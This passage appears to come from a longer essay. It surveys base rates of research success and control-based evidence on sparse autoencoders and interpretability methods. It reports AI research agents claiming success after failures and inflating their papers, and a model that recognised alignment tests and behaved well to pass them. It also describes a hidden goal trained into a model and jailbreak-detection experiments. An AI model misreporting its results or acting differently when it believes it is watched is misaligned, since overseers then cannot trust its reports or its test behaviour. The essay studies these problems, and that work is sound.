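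The 96% is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them, and Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* describes the field's power as notoriously low. Suppose that ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time, and that researchers publish every success. A 96% rate would then mean that they publish only about two of every 56 failures. They could also reach 96% without hiding any studies, by reanalysing the data until they get a positive result or by rewriting the hypothesis to fit the result.

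The two groups of papers may differ in other ways. For example, researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would make 44% too low for psychology as a whole. Scheel and colleagues discuss several explanations and consider it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias and false positives. A 44% success rate wouldn't reflect badly on the field. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, it would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true.

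### Software changes tested on users

Large software companies often run A/B tests, in which they show a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. The company has a record of each test whether or not the change helps. Each idea that Microsoft tested had seemed good enough to somebody to build, but only a third improved the measure they were meant to improve, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). Another third made no clear difference and the final third did harm, according to slides by Dmitriev (2016).

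Other companies report even lower success rates. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) list 15% for Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. They treat these as rough figures because companies count successes differently. Google's 10%, for example, is the share of about 12,000 experiments in 2009 that led to a business change, and a company may decide against a change even if it improved the measure.

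A success rate can be low because the easy improvements have already been made, which is the explanation a 2013 Bing blog post gives for the search engine's rate. It can also be low because nobody understands the subject well yet. The 2012 paper by Kohavi and colleagues describes the rates in such areas as "much worse" but gives no number.

Records like these help in judging a showcase result. In 2021 a website about A/B tests reported that a new page design had increased conversions (visits that end in a purchase, for example) by 337%. The old design had 3 conversions from 82 visitors and the new one had 12 from 75. The 2022 paper describes this improvement as far larger than any its authors had seen in tens of thousands of tests. It calculates that so small a test had only a 3% chance of detecting even a large improvement of 10%. If 33% of tested ideas succeeded, as at Microsoft, 63% of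 positive results from such tests would still be false. The test could quite easily have detected a real quadrupling of conversions, but the authors' experience suggests that such effects almost never happen. The website later added a warning that the test was too small.

Even when every attempt is counted, the wrong measure can make a failure look like a success. When a bug made Bing show very poor search results, searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again, and they clicked on more adverts because the ordinary results were so bad.

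### Good ideas on paper

Researchers usually choose projects by how promising they sound. To test how well this works, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea about language models to carry out (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025). People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from.

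| | Overall score for the idea (out of 10) | Overall score for the finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much further. Their lower final score could be due to chance when each project counts once, but the difference in how far the two groups fell is statistically clear. More importantly for base rates, scores before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases. Reviewers of the bare ideas had often assumed that the method would work, and noticed missing baselines and weak experiments only once they could see the experiments. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the gap may differ in other kinds of research.

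Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish. Only one stopped because the idea was too vague, and the other 22 had personal reasons. Without that information, a reader might have suspected that people had abandoned the worst ideas.

### Four attempts at autonomous research

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and judged results, while Anthropic's Claude Code did most of the programming and writing. The four ideas had already passed a selection process that started from more than 135 published papers, but three of them still failed.

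The first project was about cooperating with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The model kept going back to an outdated version of the game software, despite instructions to use another, and wrote a simplified skeleton of the proposed method.

The second combined a planning method with a model of an unpredictable world. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the central idea with a simpler standard method. The test was also too easy to distinguish the new system from the baseline, since both avoided nearly every accident. Even with a harder test, a single run with one random seed would have been weak evidence.

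In the third, a system was supposed to learn from the features a vision model extracts from an image instead of from the raw pixels. Claude Code rebuilt the baseline and accidentally gave it zeros in place of its rewards. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

The fourth project tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. The method collects several answers to the same prompt and flags the prompt if their meanings differ a lot. Having learned from the earlier failures, Trehan and Chopra chose the idea because it looked feasible rather than because it was especially new. The method missed 85–98% of the jailbreaks. One of the agents then changed the research question to why the method fails. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time,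 so the method classifies the prompt as harmless. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including the paper on this project.

The success rate is one in four if success means a finished paper, and zero in four if it means that the original idea worked. Someone who saw only the accepted paper would count one success in one attempt. Four attempts are far too few to estimate a base rate, since one success in four is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%.

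The agents' own reports would have been an unreliable way to count failures. They repeatedly reported success after obvious failures, partly because the agents that judged the results relied on summaries written during the experiments and didn't check the raw output. When drafting papers, Claude Code would describe the work as "the first ever paper" in its area, whatever the results. Trehan and Chopra suspect that this optimism came from training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they didn't test this. The evaluator did notice that the second project had drifted from its plan, and it rated the third "Low" for how faithfully the code followed the idea. But people ended most of the failed experiments and had to tone down the finished paper.

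### Larger logs from 2026

Agents can now run many experiments and easily keep a complete log. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days, with a fixed time limit for each experiment and a single measure of success. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (3%), according to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). A run on a larger setup kept 29 changes from 276 experiments (11%), according to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*.

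With a false-positive rate of 5%, 700 useless changes would produce about 35 apparent improvements, so Karpathy's count of 20 proves little by itself. The 11% faster training on a larger model with all 20 changes combined is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many of them contributed to the speedup.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had three language models propose 500 ideas each for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and tested the ideas automatically. The existing method scored 48.0%. Ideas for new algorithms did worse on average, scoring between 44.5% and 46.5% depending on the model that proposed them. The best idea overall scored 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

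Si and colleagues also tried a second task, which was to train a language model to a given standard as quickly as possible. The best AI solution cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. A showcase could include only the mathematics task, where AI beat the best person, and still be accurate. Si and colleagues reported both tasks, and warned that they hadn't tested whether the winning ideas carry over to larger models or other data.

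In *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan took five published AI papers, removed the new method from each, and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to find its own. The agent made three attempts at each paper and beat the older baselines in only one of the 15. But one run also beat the solution in a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. An accurate headline could therefore report either that AI outperformed a top research paper or that it failed in 14 of 15 attempts.

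All of these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two research questions that have no such score, taken from papers that weren't yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original papers' authors graded the agent's papers like conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did all the engineering without help, but it tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, it mostly added caveats, and it finished with over half the money unspent.

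A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two questions also can't show how the newer models of late 2026 would do, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. But their method avoids a weakness of ordinary peer review, where a company can submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

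The result of a single attempt can mislead. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a collection of scientific programming tasks, agents' first three tries included both a success and a failure for 28% of model-task pairs.

| Attempts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 71 registered reports in psychology | The first hypothesis had a positive result | 44% |
| Software changes at Microsoft | The change improved its target measure | About 33% |
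| About 12,000 experiments at Google | The experiment led to a business change | About 10% |
| Karpathy's 700 experiments | The change improved training | 3% |
| 15 *ResearchGym* runs | The agent beat the older baselines | 7% |
| 4 autonomous research projects | The project produced a finished paper | 25% |
| 2 open-ended research questions | The original authors would accept the paper | 0% |

### Which attempts are comparable?

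The rates in this table range from 0% to 44%, so no single one can be reliably applied to the next new idea. Even within one record, the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Karpathy's record can be counted as 700 attempts, of which 3% worked, or as one attempt that succeeded.

To estimate how likely a new interpretability method is to succeed, we could compare it with software changes, drug candidates or new scientific fields. The best comparison depends on what the group announcing the method claims. If it claims that the method improves a score on the model it studied, software changes are a reasonable comparison, and the base rate of success might be 10% to 33%. The lower end is probably safer, because researchers understand the inside of a neural network less well than companies understand their websites.

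If the claim is that safety teams will come to rely on the method, the method must pass several stages, as a drug candidate does. It has to work on the first model, then on larger ones, then beat simpler baselines, and finally be worth the trouble in daily use. If it had a 50% chance at each stage, it would pass all four about 6% of the time.

The boldest claim is that this line of research will eventually explain how neural networks work. Research with that aim is comparable to a new scientific field. Nobody has a complete list of new fields, because the failed ones are mostly forgotten, so the 1% in the next table is only a guess.

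An early success is also weaker evidence for a bolder claim. A good experiment can favour success 16 to 1 when the claim is about a score, as in the earlier calculations. But many research programmes that eventually fail produce impressive early results. If half of the failures and practically all of the successes do so, an impressive early result favours eventual success only 2 to 1.

| Claim about the method | Comparable attempts | Chance before the early result | Chance after it |
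|---|---|---|---|
| It improves a score on the model studied | Software changes | 10–33% | 64–89% |
| Safety teams will rely on it | Drug candidates | 6% | 12% |
| It will lead to an explanation of neural networks | New scientific fields | 1% | 2% |

The last two rows use invented numbers, which anyone with better ones should replace. But the same experiment can make the narrow claim likely and leave the broad one very unlikely, which is why the first-step fallacy is so tempting. People who are rightly impressed by the result may not notice that they have gone from accepting the narrow claim to accepting the broad one.

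### A good bet can be a bad prediction

New ideas are still worth trying. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a change to the way Bing displayed advert headlines. It needed only a few days' work, but managers gave it low priority among hundreds of proposals and it waited more than six months, according to a Harvard Business Review article quoted by GoodUI. The change then raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. One success like this can pay for many failures, and the managers' mistake shows the risk of testing only the ideas that look best.

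Low success rates also matter less when attempts take few resources and a computer can identify the good ones. If each run has a 1 in 15 chance of beating the baseline, 30 runs have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. However, the agent in *ResearchGym* may not have had the same chance on every task.

Expensive projects can be worthwhile too. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of a result worth $40 million. On average it returns $2 million, twice its cost, so a funder who can afford to lose the money should probably pay for it, even though it has a 95% chance of failing. Even a funder who pays for 20 independent projects like this has a 36% chance of getting nothing.

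Now suppose the project has an impressive early result, of a kind seen in every successful project and half of the failed ones. Its chance of success rises from 5% to 9.5%, and the average return rises to $3.8 million. The funder has good reason to continue, and perhaps to pay more, but the project will still fail about nine times in ten, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that the $40 million result is on its way.

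The bet also depends on estimates of the chance of success and the value of success, which usually come from people who want the money. Before the early result, the project would just break even on average if the chance were 2.5% instead of 5%, or if success were worth $20 million instead of $40 million. If both estimates are double the true values, the project loses half of the money on average.

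## Mechanistic interpretability: findings tested against controls

Researchers can evaluate a new interpretability method better by testing it against a control than by relying on base rates, which give only a rough first guess. A control is a version of the experiment that leaves out the thing they are looking for. For example, if a method finds thousands of meaningful features in a language model, researchers can apply it to a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. If the method finds almost as many features there, the original result is weak evidence about what the language model learned. Researchers can also check whether a simpler method works as well.

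Many of these tests concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to find features.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns

Researchers first run a large amount of text through a language model and record its activations at one layer. In Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, each token (a word or part of a word) produces a list of 2,304 numbers. The SAE's encoder turns this into a much longer list, for example one with 73,728 entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder has a direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by the entry's value and adds the results to rebuild the original 2,304 numbers.

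Both parts start out random, so the first attempts are badly wrong. Training then adjusts them, over hundreds of millions of tokens, to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the entries' values

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Suppose the SAE can rebuild some activations in two ways. It can use two entries with values of 2 and 1.5, with a squared error of 0.25, or one entry with a value of 2.5, with a squared error of 1. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.6 and 1.25, so training favours two entries. If λ is 1, the losses are 3.75 and 3.5, so training favours one. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on λ, which researchers choose.

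The penalty also pushes every value towards zero, even the correct ones. To avoid this, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and kept only a fixed number of the largest entries, a design called TopK.

Neither version of the loss measures what an entry means or whether the model uses it. Researchers hope the entries will match features of the model, and usually call them "features" before checking. A low loss doesn't show that they match, because an SAE can achieve one without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could rebuild everything perfectly with one active entry at a time, by having an entry for every possible set of activations.

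### Labels and galleries

An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have language models label them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure, giving GPT-4o mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated each feature and having it write a short description, such as "math expressions". Another copy of GPT-4o mini then used the description to guess which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 50%.

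An explanation of a feature can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored highly under an earlier procedure, although the feature was inactive for most uses of the word. Randomly chosen passages rarely contain "stop", so they seldom expose this mistake.

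A gallery of clear features is weak evidence about how many of an SAE's features are clear. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. If only 1% of them had a clear meaning, there would still be 160,000 to choose a gallery from. A random sample is much more informative. If 100 randomly chosen features were all clear, we could be fairly confident that at least 97% of the full set were clear.

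Even the average score over a random sample of features can mislead. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that some features are active very often and hard to interpret. A plain average gives these features no more weight than features that are hardly ever active, so the researchers tried weighting each feature's score by how often it was active.

### Networks that have learned nothing

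Researchers used random networks as controls before SAEs became popular. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's decision. They showed that these maps can still look plausible after researchers replace the network's parameters with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results for most of the field's main methods, including probes, SAEs and circuits.

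*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for how many there were, and some were positive by chance. The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after randomising its parameters. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several measurements of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could also partly predict this.

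A correction for multiple comparisons removes this kind of correlation. But some effects are well above chance yet no larger than in a random network. A random network preserves some information about its input words, and those words help predict whether a review is positive. A probe that beats chance therefore doesn't show that a network has learned about sentiment. When the paper compared probes on trained networks with probes on random ones, some findings disappeared and many of the remaining effects shrank substantially.

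Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the same control for SAEs on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random parameters, then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels. For the largest model, with almost seven billion parameters, the scores were similar for the trained and random versions.

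Another control replaced the numbers that usually represent each word with fresh random ones every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because they process a word in much the same way each time it appears, which lets an SAE find a feature for that word that is easy to label.

Features in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. If both labels are accurate, a feature for the word "Tuesday" can get the same label score as one for approaching deadlines.

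The scores also differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer network in 2023. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which readers could easily take as a judgement on SAEs. The new title attributes the problem to the metrics. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

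### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they generated from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were common and many were rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and the features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

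When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Recovery can therefore depend heavily on the SAE's design, so neither result justifies a claim about SAEs in general. Real features also tend to occur together, unlike these artificial ones.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so a test on Gemma 2 2B compared normal SAEs with deliberately restricted versions. One had a random decoder that training couldn't change, and another had a random encoder. In a third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

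The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as the normal one, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.85 for explaining the activations and 0.88 compared with 0.90 for its labels. It did at least as well as the normal one when the SAEs were used to edit facts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

A completely random decoder lowered the scores more, to 0.58 for explaining the activations and from about 0.73 to about 0.6 for editing facts. But in one comparison, a single feature identified concepts such as sentiment with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in the normal SAE. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Reporting the best of many variants of a method creates the same selection problem.

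Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" normal SAEs, but this depends mostly on the soft-frozen version. That version is not fully random, because training could turn each of its directions by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature. Turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises their similarity from about 0 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. The encoder could also learn freely. The near-tie shows that the tests are poor at distinguishing a good SAE from a restricted one, not that SAEs are no better than random. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

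### Simple methods on the same task

Even if SAE features are real, a simpler tool may be more useful. Smith and colleagues tested this on a practical problem, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 examples, then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

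They had expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns. Instead, an ordinary probe on all the activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones.

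Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on new prompts when they used the SAEs' reconstructed activations instead of the originals, so the SAEs had probably discarded some of the information the probes needed.

The SAEs did help find a flaw in the data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in their formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have used this as a shortcut. The team fixed the flaw before comparing the methods, and the fix may also have helped the ordinary probes. They think they could probably have found the flaw without SAEs, given more time.

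Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that did better on unfamiliar data, because relying on a few clear concepts isn't necessarily the best way to classify prompts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been fine, but such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The experiment is good evidence about which tool to use for detecting harmful requests, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real, since the model may have no single feature for "harmful request".

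In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison. SAE probes sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of those methods brought no consistent improvement, so some of the individual wins may have been luck. SAEs had also looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results.

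The same researchers had earlier published a more favourable account. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead authors described their new results as "substantially more negative". The DeepMind team also cites disappointing results on steering, from AxBench by Wu and colleagues, and on unlearning (making a model forget chosen knowledge). These results and its own experiment led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

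### How good are the measurements?

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by replacing a language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0, but rises to 12 when researchers replace the activations at one layer with zeros and to 2.2 when they use the SAE's reconstructions instead. The SAE avoids 9.8 points of the 10-point increase, so they can report that it "recovered" 98% of the loss.

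Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss on this measure. But the measure's baseline, replacing a whole layer with zeros, damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts only as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4's own training took.

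Both figures are correct, because large language models need much more training to reduce their loss slightly. The second better shows how much is missing, although it doesn't mean the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's features. An SAE that is a poor substitute for part of a model may still be useful for finding things in it.

SAEBench is a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking their scores as SAEs were trained, and trying some on artificial data with known features. Two of the six measures, which involve deleting features linked to a concept, failed badly. At some settings their scores fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

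The table compares three measures at particular settings. The last column gives the smallest score difference between two SAEs, each tested once, that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts, with 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Deleting features for one concept without affecting others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

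Chanin also trained four similar versions of one type of SAE, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven were basic measures of reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. If someone trained each version only once, the one that scored best might therefore have done so by chance. The measures agreed better when the SAEs were very different from each other.

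In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected label scores more than the type of SAE did. On one measure for a small Pythia model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

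Average scores were fairly stable, but the ranking of individual features was not. On three of the four measures, scoring the features on two random sets of examples produced top-ten lists that overlapped about as much as two random lists would. With about 250 features, two random lists of ten share fewer than one feature on average. A gallery of the highest-scoring features could therefore change almost entirely if researchers repeated the scoring with different examples.

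Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are consistent, which they must be before anyone can test whether they are accurate. One of the least reliable measures in their study was the main one Heap and colleagues used for their random networks. However, Heap and colleagues' conclusion depends on averages over 100 features, and a second measure gave them similar results.

### Whether features do anything

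A feature can be present in a network without the network using it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish several claims that are easy to confuse. If a probe can detect French in a model's activations, the information is there. If changing the activations changes the model's output in the expected way, the model probably uses that information, but researchers need more experiments to find out what role it plays. If removing a component has little effect on the output, the component may still be useful, because other parts of the network can compensate for its loss.

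Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features work as expected in a tiny artificial model with 22 well-represented features. The usual test counts a feature as recovered if one of the SAE's directions closely matches it. All 22 passed, but in a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the matching features never became active when the true feature was present, compared with two in a good SAE.

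Part of the explanation is that a network can store two features, such as "hot" and "cold", as opposite directions. An SAE feature can be active in only one direction, so it may activate for "hot" but not for "cold". The usual test disregards the sign and counts the feature as a match for both. Researchers could still use this direction to steer the model towards "cold", but they couldn't infer that "cold" was absent just because the feature was inactive.

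Bal then examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Only seven of 83 concepts had a close match, and one of the seven matches never became active when it should have. One in seven is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 58%, so this experiment can't show how common the fault is. The small number of matches is also hard to interpret, because Bal chose the concepts and wrote the examples by hand.

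### When the report and the code disagree

Controls are useful only if researchers carry them out as described. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research along with their code. People wrote ten of them, and AI agents wrote the other 20, half to replicate published work and half to answer open questions.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one inconsistency or similar fault in the argument. A missing software package could count as a problem, and a project failed a check if any of three automated evaluations found a fault, so these figures don't mean that nearly all the conclusions were wrong. The human projects also had problems with running the code.

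Some discrepancies were more serious. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit that predicts acronyms, but a new run gave 0.72 because the agent had calculated the original figure from only some of the examples. The correct figure supported its claim more strongly, so not every mistake came from exaggeration. In another project, code that was supposed to check whether examples were valid only checked whether they appeared on a list.

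The automated evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems people had identified, and 51 more they had missed. Its agreement with the human judges was over 80%, but fell to about 45% when it couldn't run the code. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge. Still, the drop suggests that a fluent report is a poor guide to whether the experiment was sound.

### What interpretability has found

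The best positive results also come from tests the method could have failed. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases in the company's usual alignment tests. It had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

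This was a success on an important problem, because the ordinary tests were no longer informative. But the 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in normal use. The steering removed only part of the awareness, and changing a model's activations can cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Researchers can help to rule them out by adding random vectors of the same size and checking whether the model behaves just as badly.

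The researchers didn't need to understand the model in detail. They made the steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and using SAEs gave no better results. The case therefore supports working with a model's internal activity, but not using SAEs to do so.

In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged other researchers to find it without being told what it was. This is a much stronger test than a gallery of examples, because the designers know the right answer and can tell when a plausible explanation is wrong. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Marks later noted that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, had also proved a good baseline. SAEs could therefore help find the goal, but finding it without them was easier than it had seemed.

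SAEs have also revealed things researchers weren't looking for. Google DeepMind's examples include features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and signs that a model plans ahead. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the results conflict because SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

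This distinction fits most of the evidence. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests can collect examples and train a probe, which will often work at least as well as an SAE. But nobody can collect examples of a problem they haven't thought of, so a tool that suggests possibilities is valuable even if many of them are wrong. Each suggestion then needs a test. A few striking discoveries show that SAEs can find unexpected things, but without a count of fruitless searches, we don't know how many hours researchers spend for each discovery, or whether reading the model's output would have led to it sooner.

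Marks thinks unexpected problems account for only about 35% of interpretability's likely value, and sees a third use for it when researchers know what they want to detect but can't collect clean examples. For example, they might want to know whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person wants to hear. If the two answers match in all the available data, ordinary probes can't separate them. Marks and colleagues tried a simpler version of the problem, removing the influence of gender from a classifier that identifies people's professions, without examples that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words worked well too, so the argument still needs a harder test.

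### How far a complete account is

The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would list all of a model's features and let researchers work out everything it does. The evidence for this is poor. With an SAE in place at just one layer, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, and a full account would have to cover every layer and the connections between them. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random numbers. If so, no single SAE's list can be definitive. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which individual features differed between SAEs but the broader groups of directions they occupied stayed much the same, so there may be stable structure at a coarser level.

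Circuits have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. More data won't always help researchers choose between them, because several can fit all the observations equally well. Researchers would then need new experiments for which the explanations make different predictions.

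Google DeepMind's team considers near-complete reverse engineering "far out of reach", but accepts that more time and investment might change this. Most of the experiments with controls used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and SAE designs are still improving. A better SAE could overturn some of the negative results if it clearly beats the random versions and simple probes that matched or beat earlier SAEs.

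## Mechanistic interpretability: how its results were read, 2020 to 2026

The hope that SAEs would list everything in a network depends on superposition, and researchers first argued for superposition from a single example. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata were studying InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They then found a circuit in which the network's car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons.

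In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which described a circuit that stores information about cars in neurons that detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought a network does this when it runs out of neurons. In their view, the car and dog information don't interfere with each other, and later neurons can recover the car information. *Zoom In* described its main claims as speculative.

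If the superposition hypothesis were right, researchers could learn very little from a neuron's responses, because the network could have combined its features in many other ways that work almost as well. They would first have to use a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate the features, and study that network instead.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata called the example a mistake. He wrote that it was the only such circuit he and his colleagues had shown, and the only one he ever saw. He now thinks that no later neuron recovers the car signal from those dog neurons, so nothing was hidden there. He doesn't know of a second published circuit with the right structure.

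One example is enough to propose a hypothesis, but it can't show how common something is. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) looked for other evidence in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks on artificial data and found that superposition does happen in them. For example, a network with room for two independent directions could store five features by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. When one feature is active, its two neighbours seem to be active at about 31% of its strength. The network can remove these false signals by subtracting a little from every reading, and it loses little accuracy if the features are rarely active together.

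*Toy Models of Superposition* studied networks simple enough for the researchers to know every feature in advance. Because the networks were so simple, the paper also said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Two studies from 2023 also gave the field reasons, independent of the car circuit, to give up on neurons in language models. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater had no idea what it did. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

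### From 512 neurons to a solved problem

The Anthropic study was *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues chose a one-layer model with 512 neurons, which was about the simplest language model that had the problem. They used an SAE to split its activity into more than 4,000 features, most of which were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

Anthropic went further in its announcement, writing that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. In other words, the method that had worked on 512 neurons would probably work on a large model with enough effort and computing power.

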